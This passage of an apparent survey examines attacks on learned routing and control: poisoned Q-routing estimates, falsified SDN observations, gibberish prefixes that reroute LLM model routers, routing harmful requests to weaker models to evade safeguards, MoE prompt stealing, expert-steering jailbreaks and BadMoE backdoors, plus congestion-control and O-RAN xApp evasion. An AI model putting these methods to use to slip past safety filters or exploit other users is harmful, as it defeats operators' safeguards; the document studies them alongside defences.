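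Boyan and Littman saw this kind of persistence without an attacker. Q-routing adapted quickly when they raised the load on their simulated network, but when they lowered it again, the routers adapted much more slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. This suggests that an outsider might get a similar result by congesting a link for a while and then stopping, without forging any messages.

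In a variant called *full echo*, a router requests the current estimate from all its neighbours, including those it isn't using, every time it makes a decision. A false high estimate therefore disappears soon after the attack ends. However, a false low estimate can attract traffic from routers that would otherwise never have contacted the attacker.

Suppose an attacker controls router M, which is 8 milliseconds from the destination. Its neighbour X estimates 9 milliseconds to the destination through M and 4 through the honest router Y. Farther away, router W estimates 5 milliseconds through X and 4 through V. The attacker makes M report a remaining time of 0. In each round, X updates its estimate before W does, while the estimates through Y and V stay the same.

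| Round | X's estimate through M | X sends to | W's estimate through X | W sends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | Y | 5 | V |
| 1 | 5 | Y | 5 | V |
| 2 | 3 | M | 4.5 | V |
| 3 | 2 | M | 3.75 | X |
| 4 | 1.5 | M | 3.125 | X |

After three rounds, W is sending its packets to X, which passes them to M. If M forwards them, they take 10 milliseconds to arrive instead of 4. X reports its own estimate unaltered throughout, so authenticating its messages wouldn't reveal the problem. Even if M drops every packet, the estimates stay low because no router compares them with actual deliveries.

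In basic Q-routing, X would not have sent packets through M, because X's estimate for M was 9 and X updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. The attacker would have needed a router already on a popular route. Full echo therefore fixes one weakness but creates another. Even without attackers, the simulated routers with full echo kept switching between two bottlenecks under heavy load, and packets took longer than with basic Q-routing.

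Q-routing is a version of the Bellman–Ford method, in which routers find shortest paths by exchanging distances. A false distance can spread through Bellman–Ford in the same way, so learning isn't the main cause of the spread. Q-routing also uses measured delay, which an attacker can raise by slowing a link.

### Poisoning a network controller

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the clearest experiments on poisoning a learned controller. In software-defined networking, a central program, also called a controller, gives the switches their instructions. The learned model worked through that program to isolate infected machines, reconnect others, or move an important server. It did not choose routes for packets, so the results apply to learned routing only by analogy.

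The emulated network had 32 nodes, three of them infected at the start. The model observed which nodes were infected and which links were on. Its reward depended on keeping the server safe and keeping as many healthy nodes as possible connected to it. Han and colleagues trained two versions with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Without interference, one saved 21 nodes and the other saved 20.

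They first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards during training, choosing the ones that would most increase the loss. Training took longer, but the model still learned the best actions. They then falsified the model's observations. In each one, the attacker could make one healthy node look infected and one infected node look healthy. The average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for one version and from 20 to 4.9 for the other.

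The attacker changed at most one reward in twenty but could change every observation, so the results do not show that false observations are far more dangerous than false rewards. Han and colleagues also tried an attack that altered only the first three steps of each training run, and it remained effective. Since the best defence took only four isolating moves, three steps may still have covered most of the important decisions.

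The attack also worked under other limits on the attacker, which makes it look more practical. When the attacker could falsify only a few fixed nodes, the model still saved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without an attack. An attacker who couldn't see the model did almost as well by training a substitute and using it to pick the false observations. This transfer attack worked even when the substitute used the other learning algorithm. However, the attacker knew the whole network layout, and the experiment didn't test a hand-written controller against the same false observations.

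Han and colleagues also tested a simple defence, which raised positive rewards by 5% to encourage the model to keep using actions that had worked. It made the training much less vulnerable. They called the result preliminary and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

Controllers without a learned component can also receive a false picture of the network. To find a link, a conventional controller typically has one switch send a special packet out of a chosen port. The controller assumes that whichever switch returns the packet is at the other end of the link. If a hostile switch passes the packet on to a third switch, the controller records a link that does not exist. Cryptographic checks do not stop this relay because the hostile switch forwards the packet unchanged. *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor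 and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source controllers and ten methods of finding links, and found all of them vulnerable to at least one attack of this general kind.

*Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a hostile controller or application plants forwarding rules that misdirect link discovery packets, giving the targeted controller a false map of the network. On a 36-node network, the false map was 92% similar to the real one, yet it drew over 60% more flows to a location where the attacker could eavesdrop. The attacker used reinforcement learning to design the false map, but the targeted controller did not need to use any learning itself. A learned router that relied on the same map would also be misled.

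Few published attacks from 2025 or 2026 appear to target learned routing directly. *Transformer-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learned methods for communication networks, discusses hostile routing between nearby devices, but in the work it describes, the learned model is the defence. The model checks for signs of malicious behaviour and routes traffic around compromised nodes. An attacker might turn such a model against the network by making healthy nodes look compromised, much as the false observations did in Han and colleagues' experiment.

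## Manipulating the choice of model or expert

A model router uses the text of a query to choose a model, so anyone who can submit a query can try to influence the choice without slowing a link or falsifying a measurement. A packet router, by contrast, can usually choose a path without using the message's content.

### What a model router saves, and what an attack costs

Suppose the repair service has two language models, a cheap, weak one that can answer questions about opening hours and an expensive, strong one that can diagnose an unusual fault. A small classifier gives each query *x* a score S(x), which estimates how much the query needs the strong model. The router uses the strong model if S(x) is at least a threshold τ, and the weak model otherwise. To set τ, the company scores a sample of typical queries and picks the value that sends an affordable share of them to the strong model.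 If it can afford half, τ is the median score.

If an answer costs 1 unit from the weak model and 10 from the strong one, and each model handles half the queries, the average cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 units. An attack that sent every query to the strong model would raise this to 10, an increase of 82%. But customers normally control only their own queries. If the attacker submits a tenth of all queries and gets them all sent to the strong model, the average rises to 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.95, only 8% more.

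At worst, the company pays about what it would have paid using only the strong model. Losing the router's saving matters most if the company has already passed it on to its customers. At a price of 7 units per query, the company earns 1.5 on an average query but loses 3 on each one that a customer pushes to the strong model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) describe the customer's motive as arbitrage, because the customer gets the strong model for less than it costs to buy directly.

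Someone who only wants to increase the company's bill could ask difficult questions without attacking the router. An attack is more useful to a customer who wants a cheap answer to an easy question, since it has to change the router's choice without making the answer worse.

### A prefix that works with any query

Shafran and colleagues first tried instructing the router to choose the strong model, for example by telling it to treat the query as complex. This didn't work well, because the routers they tested are trained to score text and they score an instruction like any other text.

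Shafran and colleagues then searched for a short string of tokens that raises the score when placed in front of a query. The search starts with a row of identical tokens, such as exclamation marks. In each of up to 100 rounds, it picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps the version with the highest score. They ran the search with no query attached, so an attacker can compute one prefix and reuse it for every query. The resulting prefixes look like gibberish made of fragments of words, numbers and code. Finding one on a single graphics processor took about half an hour on average for the slowest router.

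The tests covered four open-source routers, using 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school maths problems. When the attacker had white-box access, the prefixes redirected 73% to 100% of weak-model queries to the strong model, depending on the router and question type. They never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could safely add a prefix to every query.

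The transfer attacks were less reliable. Prefixes that Shafran and colleagues built on one router rerouted between 16% and 82% of the multiple-choice questions when used against another. All four routers came from the same project and were trained on the same human preference data, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against an unfamiliar router.

Commercial services are a better test, because their designs are secret. Shafran and colleagues tried 40 prefixes on three of them in about November 2024, and the results varied widely:

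| Service | Effect of the prefixes |
|---|---|
| Unify | Moved 79% to 91% of weak-model queries, and raised the cost 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | Moved 15% to 21% of weak-model queries, and a few queries in the other direction |
| OpenRouter | Nine prefixes moved every query from Llama to GPT-4o, at over 8 times the cost, while the rest had no effect |

NotDiamond's figure is low partly because it already sent 82% of the unmodified queries to the strong model, which left little room for an increase. With OpenRouter, an attacker would only have to try a few prefixes and keep one that worked. These services may have changed since the tests. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a more recent attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute router to imitate the target and then searches for text to add at the end of a query.

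The gibberish did little harm to the answers. Some responses mentioned the jumbled characters but still answered the question. When the strong model was much better than the weak one, the attacker got better answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct maths answers rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. When the two models performed about equally well, quality hardly changed, so a customer would have gained almost nothing from the attack, but the company would still have paid more.

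### Why filtering out gibberish fails

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so gibberish usually has high perplexity. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a filter that rejected queries above a perplexity of 55 caught 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of normal queries.

They then changed the search so that it looked for a prefix *c* with the highest value of

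S(c) − α |PPL(c) − ρ|,

where PPL is perplexity, ρ is the average perplexity of normal queries, and α sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal. With the same threshold, the filter now caught none of the attacks in that test. Across ten prefixes per router, perplexity ranked an attacked maths problem as more suspicious than a normal one about 66% to 71% of the time. For the other two kinds of question, the figure was between 50% and 55%, barely better than tossing a coin.

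The new prefixes still moved between 51% and 100% of weak-model queries. Shafran and colleagues say that evading the filter does not significantly reduce the attack's success, but for one router the share of multiple-choice questions moved fell from 100% to 66%. The filter can therefore make the attack less effective, though it doesn't stop it.

More powerful filters cost more. The company could use another language model to rewrite each query or judge whether it looks natural, but it would then pay for an extra model call on every query to protect a system meant to save money. Rewriting queries might also make the answers worse.

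A cheaper option is to limit how often each customer can use the strong model. For the repair service, a limit of 60% of each customer's questions would cap that customer's average cost at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 units, whatever text the customer added. The company wouldn't need to recognise an attack. However, the limit would give worse service to an honest customer with many hard questions, and an attacker could get around it by opening new accounts. Shafran and colleagues discussed such limits but did not test them.

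### Pushing queries to the weaker model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies three goals an attacker might have: raising the cost, lowering answer quality, and getting around the strong model's safeguards. For the last two, the attacker wants the router to pick the weak model. The tests used the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. The table gives the results for Shafran and colleagues' search method, which uses only the router's scores. Zhang and colleagues call this gray-box access.

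| Goal | Queries moved, across the four routers | Effect on the matrix-factorisation router |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | 86% to 99% of maths problems | Score on maths problems rose from 38 to 57.6, because the strong model answered nearly all of them |
| Lower quality | 10% to 95% of maths problems | Score fell from 38 to 15.1 |
| Weaker safeguards | 9% to 92% of harmful requests | Share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4% |

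Moving queries to the weak model is harder, probably because a strange prefix tends to make a query look more complicated. On one router, the prefixes meant to lower quality hardly changed the weak model's share of the maths problems. The high figures in the last two rows come from the matrix-factorisation router, so they don't describe routers in general.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker pursuing either of the first two goals intercepts other people's queries and adds the prefix. Encryption and authentication would stop someone on the network path from doing that. An attacker who has broken into the customer's own device could still do it, but could also change the question or the answer directly. For raising costs, the more plausible attacker is a customer who adds the prefix to their own queries, but customers have no obvious reason to want worse answers to their own questions.

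An attack to weaken safeguards is realistic because anyone can send their own harmful request. Even without an attack, the router weakens safeguards compared with using only the strong model. The strong model alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests, and the weak model alone to 76%. A router that splits the requests evenly should give about 43%, close to the 42.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured before they added any prefix. In this case, installing the router did as much harm as the attack on it.

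The even split was a choice in the experiment, but harmful requests also often went to the weak model in other tests. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routing between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B, and found that most harmful requests in a standard test set went to Mistral-7B. A dangerous request can be short and simple, so a router that scores only difficulty is unlikely to send it to the safer model. A company could address this by checking for harmful requests before routing, or by giving the weak model equally good safeguards.

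Zhang and colleagues also repeat a claim by Adversa AI, a security company, that adding "Respond quickly" to a harmful query could make GPT-5's router pick a less secure model. Their own experiments did not include GPT-5 and so do not confirm the claim.

### A detector trained on known attacks

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector, also called RerouteGuard. It is a small neural network that predicts whether two queries are of the same kind, meaning both normal or both attacked. Some training pairs contain a normal query and the same query with an attack prefix, so the network has to learn what the prefix changes. The detector compares each new query with four queries known to be normal, and blocks it if the network predicts that they differ in kind in more than half of the comparisons. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

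In tests with new prefixes from the same attack methods, the detector's accuracy was at least 99% on all four sets of queries. It cut the success rate of attacks that push queries to the strong model from around 95% to zero. A simpler detector that checked one query at a time wrongly flagged more than 85% of the normal multiple-choice and maths questions. Having the four routers vote didn't help, because the prefixes worked on most of them at once.

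Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues report an average rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 queries are attacks and the detector catches them all. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would also block about 250 ordinary queries, so roughly 70% of the queries it blocked would be legitimate.

The company could send suspicious queries to the weak model instead of blocking them, an option Shafran and colleagues mention for their perplexity filter. This would work against a customer trying to get expensive answers cheaply. But an attacker who wants weaker safeguards would get them, so the right response depends on the attacker's goal.

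Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and searched for prefixes that would fool both it and the router. With white-box access, the attacks succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Since a single prefix can work with many queries, an attacker could reuse the successful ones. When attackers had access only to scores, the attacks never succeeded. However, the search used one fixed balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector, and another balance might have worked.

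A router that retrains on the results of its own past choices could also be vulnerable to poisoning. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a feedback loop in such routers. As in Q-routing, an option the router has stopped choosing produces no new evidence, so a mistake can persist. An attacker might be able to start such a loop deliberately by sending many chosen queries. The paper describes this attack as a possibility but does not test it.

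Most of these problems arise because the customer's text determines how much the company spends, so they can also affect routers that are not neural networks. Shafran and colleagues see no reason to think that a rule-based router would resist attack any better. A rule that sends every query over 50 words to the strong model would be even easier to exploit, because a customer could just add words. A router that chose models at random would be immune to added text, but it would waste the strong model on easy questions.

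### How experts share their capacity

A similar choice takes place inside many language models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain several separate neural networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. An expert need not specialise in a subject a person would recognise. A learned gate in the layer scores the experts for each token and selects those with the highest scores. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. In a large model, the experts may run on different machines, in which case the gate's choice also determines which machines receive the token's latent representation.

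To use the hardware efficiently, an operator processes requests from several customers together in a *batch*. In an ordinary language model, each request in a batch gets the same answer as it would alone. This can change if each expert has a limited capacity. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

capacity = kCBT/n, rounded to a whole number,

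where *B* is the number of requests, *T* the number of tokens in each, *k* the number of experts per token, *n* the number of experts in the layer, and *C* the amount of slack. With 8 requests of 12 tokens, and two of the eight experts for each token, an even split would give every expert 24 tokens. Setting *C* to 1.6 raises the limit to 38.

Suppose two customers each send two tokens, the layer ranks the same expert first for all four, and that expert can take only two. If the layer assigns tokens in order, the first customer's tokens fill the expert. The model may then send the second customer's tokens to another expert or drop them. Dropped tokens pass to the next layer unchanged. The second customer may therefore get a worse answer because of what the first one wrote.

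Hayes and colleagues showed in a small experiment that an attacker could exploit this. The victim asked the model to solve 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven requests in the batch. The attacker changed tokens at random and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and pushed out the victim's only token there. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

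Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of only about 26% and "1" about 20%, so a small disturbance was enough to reverse their order. The attacker could also make sure the victim's request was in the same batch and came last, and could see the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The attack failed when the victim's request came first, or when *C* was 2 or more.

Hayes and colleagues had to add the capacity limit to Mixtral themselves, because the standard version has none and is not vulnerable. They found that their attack failed if the operator put the requests in random order, or if the gate picked experts partly at random. They describe these two defences as making the attack less efficient, without guaranteeing protection, and did not test them against a stronger search. Removing the limit does stop this attack, but makes less efficient use of the hardware.

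### Recovering another customer's prompt

The same competition for space can reveal what another customer wrote. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studies expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full. If two tokens tie for the last place, the one that comes first in the batch gets it.

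The attacker uses this rule to check guesses. Suppose the victim has typed "pump" and the attacker already knows the first three letters. The attacker sends "pum" followed by a guess for the next letter, along with other text that fills an expert until it has one place left. If the guess is wrong, it usually has a different score from the victim's "p", and the same letter gets the place whatever the order of the requests. If the guess is "p", the scores are equal, so the order decides which letter gets the place. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and looks for a change in the output for their own request. If the output changes in the expected way, the guess was right, and the attacker can move on to the next letter.

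Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in this way, using an average of about 100 queries per letter. Each message was a single common English word of at most 11 letters, and the attacker had to consider only the lowercase letters and the space. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, which they changed to use expert-choice routing. They also rounded some of its internal values so that ties would occur.

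The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and a way to keep the victim's message in the same batch over many attempts. To interpret an output, the attacker may also have to consider every combination of experts that could have processed a token, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model. Two layers of eight experts have 2^16, or about 65,000, combinations, and a third layer would raise this to almost 17 million. Yona and colleagues say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems, although they expect others to improve it.

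Checking a guess at an entire message is much easier and takes only two queries. An attacker might use this to confirm that someone sent a particular text, but would still need to control the batch.

Both attacks require an operator to run the model so that tokens from different customers compete for the experts' limited capacity. Giving each customer's tokens a separate share would remove the competition, but might leave some capacity unused. Yona and colleagues recommend keeping customers' data independent within a batch and suggest adding randomness to make attacks harder, but they tested neither defence. Neither group tested its attack on a live service.

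The learned gate is only part of the cause, because a fixed rule that assigned tokens to experts by their spelling would create the same kind of interference if the experts had limited capacity. But the design still adds attack surface compared with a model that has no experts, since it lets one customer's text affect another's answer.

### Steering tokens towards chosen experts

Other attacks on mixture-of-experts models do not need a victim in the same batch. *Misrouter* (2026) describes a search for prompts that steer a model's tokens away from the experts that help it refuse harmful requests. This is similar to trying to get a harmful query sent to a weaker model, except that the choice happens inside a single model. The attacker can prepare the prompt on a public model and then send it to a commercial service. Some services host the same public models, so the attacker would have white-box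 knowledge of the target without breaking in.

*BadMoE* (2025) describes a backdoor that a dishonest supplier could plant. The supplier alters experts that a task rarely uses, and searches for a trigger that makes the existing gate send tokens to them. A company that tested the model on ordinary queries might never notice, because those queries seldom reach the altered experts. Removing the capacity limit would not stop either of these attacks, since neither depends on pushing out another customer's tokens.

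## Attacks on learned control of sending rates and radio access

A rate controller infers how busy the network is from delay and loss, both of which an attacker on the network path can manipulate.

### From delay and loss to a sending rate

Most controllers set a *congestion window*, the maximum amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in the network. Suppose the repair service's phone has a window of 1.2 megabits, and a packet and its acknowledgment take 50 milliseconds when the network is empty. The phone sends one window per round trip, or 24 megabits per second. If the slowest link on the path carries only 20 megabits per second, the path can hold 20 × 0.05 = 1 megabit. The other 0.2 megabits wait in a queue, which lengthens the round trip to 60 milliseconds. The controller responds to the extra delay, or to a lost packet if the queue overflows, by changing the window, which changes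 the queue and therefore the controller's next measurement.

Hand-written controllers use different signals. TCP Reno halves its window after a loss, TCP Vegas reacts to delay, and BBR estimates the capacity of the slowest link and the minimum round-trip time. Aurora replaces these rules with a neural network. In Orca, ordinary TCP responds to each acknowledgment and a neural network adjusts the window at intervals. Canopy builds on Orca and adds formal verification to the training.

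According to *CCLab*, Orca and Canopy both learn from the reward

R = D × (T − λL)/B,

where *T* is throughput, *L* is the loss rate, *B* is the maximum bandwidth, and λ sets the penalty for loss. The factor *D* is 1 as long as the round-trip time is no more than γ times the minimum. Above that, it is γ times the minimum divided by the current time. With γ = 1.5 and a minimum of 20 milliseconds, a round trip of 60 milliseconds halves the reward. A controller with a false minimum would therefore misjudge how long the queue is.

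### Making two trial rates look alike

PCC, the predecessor of PCC Vivace, tries sending rates slightly above and below its current one, scores each with a utility function based on throughput and loss, and moves towards the higher-scoring rate. Meier and colleagues describe how an attacker on the network path could stop this from working.

Suppose the phone sends at 10 megabits per second over a link that could carry 20, and PCC tests rates of 10.5 and 9.5. Normally the higher rate delivers more data, so PCC speeds up. The attacker drops enough packets during the higher trial to cancel its advantage. Dropping about one packet in ten would make the two throughputs equal, and the attacker can drop fewer because PCC also penalises loss. If the link were already full, the higher trial would lose packets anyway, and the attacker would drop packets during the lower trial instead.

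When PCC finds no clear difference, it repeats the experiment with a larger step, up to 5%, so under attack the rate keeps swinging by up to 5% either way without settling. The attacker needs to know when each trial takes place and can estimate this from the round-trip time, which programmable network devices can easily track.

A 5% swing does little harm to one phone. Staying near 10 megabits per second when it could have 20 harms it more. Meier and colleagues also suggest attacking many flows to the same destination, so that its incoming traffic fluctuates. If a thousand flows of 1 megabit per second each swung by 5% in step, their total would swing by 50 megabits per second either way. If they swung independently, most of the changes would cancel out, leaving a typical swing of less than 2 megabits per second. The attacker would therefore need to synchronize the flows as well as disrupt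 each one.

Meier and colleagues reasoned from PCC's design and did not report an experiment. They suggest that PCC could check whether packet losses keep occurring in the same kind of trial, and could use a smaller maximum step. The smaller step would reduce the swing, but the phone would still be stuck at the wrong rate.

The attack exploits PCC's experiments, so it wouldn't work in this form on TCP Reno. But an attacker who can drop packets can attack Reno more easily, since each loss Reno detects can halve its congestion window. PCC's weakness is probably less harmful to throughput than Reno's.

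### Learned and conventional controllers under the same search

The adversary in *CCLab* is a reinforcement-learning agent that watches a controller at work and learns to make it perform badly. The first version tried both to lower the link's utilisation and to raise queueing delay. The results were hard to interpret because a controller that slows down lowers utilisation but also empties the queue, which reduces delay. The researchers therefore changed the goal to lowering utilisation while keeping delay at least as high as normal.

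In one set of tests, the adversary falsified the controller's estimate of the minimum round-trip time. With changes of up to 5% either way, BBR lost about 5 percentage points of utilisation, while Canopy, Orca and Vegas each lost less than 1. With changes of up to 50%, Canopy lost 3 points, Orca 8, Vegas 11 and BBR 15. The researchers present these tests as a way to find out which measurements each controller depends on, since a real attacker would have to compromise the measuring software to set the estimate directly.

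In the more realistic tests, the adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The average change from one step to the next could not exceed 48 megabits per second, which ruled out constant jumps between the extremes but still allowed very rough conditions. The researchers trained a separate adversary against each controller, picked the worst sequence each adversary produced, and ran all six controllers on it. The comparison figures come from random sequences under the same limits.

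| Controller | Type | Utilisation, random conditions | Lowest utilisation | Queueing delay, random conditions | Highest queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 90% | 83% | 17 ms | 79 ms |
| Orca | Learned | 96% | 83% | 13 ms | 72 ms |
| TCP Vegas | Conventional | 65% | 48% | 2 ms | 26 ms |
| TCP Illinois | Conventional | 99% | 80% | 15 ms | 55 ms |
| Cubic | Conventional | 95% | 76% | 12 ms | 51 ms |
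| TCP LP | Conventional | 86% | 56% | 7 ms | 41 ms |

For most of the controllers, the lowest utilisation and the highest delay came from different sequences. The learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percentage points of utilisation, while the conventional ones lost between 17 and 30. Orca and Canopy also had higher worst-case utilisation than any of the other controllers. *CCLab* concludes that learned controllers are generally more robust.

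That conclusion depends on the measure. Orca's and Canopy's queueing delays rose by about 60 milliseconds, compared with at most 40 for the conventional controllers. Someone uploading a photo wouldn't notice, but someone on a video call might. The adversary also wasn't trying to maximise delay, so a search that did could well find worse cases. The researchers put utilisation first because most TCP connections that matter to them carry bulk data, and that choice is reasonable for file transfers.

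The search did not always find the worst conditions, even for utilisation. Cubic used 87% of the link under the sequence designed for it, but only 76% under the one designed for Vegas. The figures are therefore the worst that these searches found, and another search might change the ranking. TCP LP had a large loss, but its designers meant it for background transfers that give way to other traffic. As the bandwidth repeatedly rose and fell, a queue built up until LP cut its window sharply, and LP was then slow to use the capacity that became available.

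The learned controllers changed the window far more than the conventional controllers did, although the researchers had expected them to do better by adjusting it more smoothly. The learned controllers seem to have done well because they followed changes in bandwidth quickly, whereas Cubic followed them only loosely.

Retraining helped Orca further. When one training sequence in five was adversarial, its utilisation on the sequence designed against it rose from 85% to 92%, and its delay fell slightly. Performance under normal conditions dropped, but it is unclear by how much. *CCLab* gives Orca's utilisation on random sequences after this retraining as 95% in one place and 91% in another, down from 96%. When four training sequences in five were adversarial, utilisation on random sequences fell to 34%. *CCLab* does not report a new search against the retrained controller, so it may have a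 different, undiscovered weakness.

*CCLab* does not assume that anyone is deliberately changing the bandwidth. An outsider could imitate some of these conditions by sending bursts of traffic over the same link. However, to reduce a link from 96 to 1 megabit per second, the outsider would have to fill almost all of it, which would leave very little capacity for any controller.

### Failures in hand-written controllers

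*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searches for network conditions that make real protocol software perform poorly. The tests covered 27 protocol implementations from the Linux kernel, none of which used machine learning. The search uses a genetic algorithm that can vary both bandwidth and delay. It repeatedly keeps the most damaging conditions, then combines and randomly alters them to create new ones to test.

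Ahmed and colleagues compared each of 17 single-path TCP algorithms with all the others, once counting throughput alone and once counting throughput and delay equally. The search found conditions that put the target algorithm at a disadvantage in 448 of the 544 cases, and every algorithm had at least one substantial weakness. In a separate test, Cubic fell 46% short of the available bandwidth, compared with 24% on the worst sequence in *CCLab*. The two papers' results are not directly comparable because their searches had different limits and goals.

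One failure came from a kernel bug. The search kept the round-trip time high for about a second and then suddenly reduced it, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender treated a delayed packet as lost and resent it. After both copies arrived, the receiver failed to update its acknowledgments, and BBR eventually stopped sending until a timer expired. The search did not trigger this bug in a newer kernel. In other tests, where BBR and Cubic shared a link, one flow worked normally for 40 to 80 seconds and then dropped to a single packet at a time for the rest of the run.

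Aurora has a similar failure. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier finding that, under certain conditions, Aurora kept lowering its sending rate to the minimum and stayed there, even though the network was in excellent condition. Orca may be less exposed to this because ordinary TCP keeps adjusting its window between the neural network's decisions. Controllers like Aurora have no such backup, so we can learn little about them from Orca's results.

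On this evidence, learned controllers fail differently from conventional ones. In the direct comparison, the two learned controllers failed less severely on utilisation but more severely on added delay. There is no good evidence that learned controllers fail more often, and neither *CCLab* nor *AdvNet* measures how often damaging conditions occur on real networks.

### How radio control applications share measurements

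Mobile networks have a similar control loop in the *radio access network*, the part that connects phones to the operator's network. Operators have traditionally bought each base station as a closed system from one supplier. *Open radio access networks*, or O-RAN, split the base station into parts with standard interfaces, so that different companies can supply them. They also add controllers that run third-party software. Applications called *xApps* make decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while *rApps* handle slower tasks, such as switching off underused cells to save power.

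Many xApps use machine learning, and they share a database of measurements such as throughput and signal quality. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a working example with an xApp that detects jamming, a radio signal sent to disrupt others.

In this system, the base station records 10 milliseconds of the phone's signal. A program turns the recording into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, and saves it in the shared database. The xApp uses the image to detect whether a jammer is present. The base station uses the fastest data encoding it can unless the xApp detects a jammer, in which case it adapts the encoding to the conditions, which is slower but loses less data.

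A malicious xApp can change the image after the program saves it and before the honest xApp reads it. The honest xApp then works as designed but reports no jammer, so the base station keeps using the fast encoding while the jammer destroys the data. Authenticating the honest xApp's messages would not help, because the false report does come from that xApp. The attack does not change the radio signal.

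### Testing the attack on a radio network

An earlier paper, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), describes an attack on an xApp through the shared database. Chiejina and colleagues went further by testing the attack and a defence on a small network with real radios. The network had a base station, a user device and a jammer. One version of the xApp used spectrograms, and another used four measurements from each of 15 time windows.

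The attacker had white-box access and could write to the database. The attacks used the one-step gradient method and its stronger multi-step version, and limited the change to each input value to ε. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% with the other measurements. Guessing between two equally common answers would be right half the time, so the attack made the models consistently wrong. Network performance also fell.

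Even at ε = 0.03, the altered spectrogram looked clearly different to the human eye, but nobody would look at each image in a system that has to decide within a second.

The main defence was *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's probabilities. A model divides its scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Scores of 4 and 0 become about 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but about 60% and 40% at a temperature of 10. Chiejina and colleagues trained one model at a high temperature, then trained a second on the correct answers and the first model's probabilities, aiming to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. Under attack, the second model was 96% accurate with spectrograms and 98.3% accurate with the other measurements.

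Distillation worked better than *adversarial training*, which adds attacked examples to the training data. However, the added examples used only ε = 0.02, while the attacks went up to 0.1, so stronger examples might have narrowed the gap.

### Attacking without access to the model

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with less information. The malicious xApp does not know the target model's parameters, but it can read the model's inputs and decisions. It uses these to train several imitations, keeps the one whose decisions most often match the target's, and prepares the attack on that copy. This kind of transfer attack has an advantage in radio access networks over the same attack on a load balancer, because the shared platform may reveal the model's decisions as well as its inputs.

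Time is a harder problem. An attack that needs a new calculation for each input may take too long for a loop that finishes within a second. Gajjar and colleagues therefore also computed *universal perturbations*, each a single pattern that the attacker can add to almost any input. The pattern **u** has to satisfy

‖**u**‖ ≤ ε and Pr(C(**x** + **u**) ≠ C(**x**)) ≥ 1 − ζ,

where C(**x**) is the model's decision on input **x**. The first condition limits the size of the pattern, and the second requires it to change the decision on all but a small share ζ of inputs. The attacker can compute it in advance and simply add it when new data arrive.

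The published results for one-step attacks on the jamming detector show what this speed costs. The ranges cover five different copies of the target.

| Limit on the change, ε | Target's accuracy with a new calculation for each input | Target's accuracy with one universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% to 97% | 90% to 99% |
| 0.3 | 3% to 57% | 60% to 90% |
| 0.5 | 2% to 47% | 36% to 76% |

The universal patterns barely worked at ε = 0.1, the limit at which the white-box attack had reduced accuracy to zero. Gajjar and colleagues describe their full strategy, which includes other ways of computing the changes, as on par with the best white-box attacks. These results support a weaker claim for the universal patterns, the version that best fits the time limit.

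Slower applications give an attacker more time. An rApp may make a decision only every few minutes or hours, which is long enough to calculate a new change for each input. Gajjar and colleagues attacked a power-saving rApp on a network emulator to make it choose the most damaging option, such as switching off all the extra cells at a busy time instead of only a few.

They also report that their strategy works against distillation and adversarial training. Distillation may fail because an attacker who works from a copy doesn't need the target's gradient, which distillation can make less useful. The earlier success of distillation is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who prepares for it.

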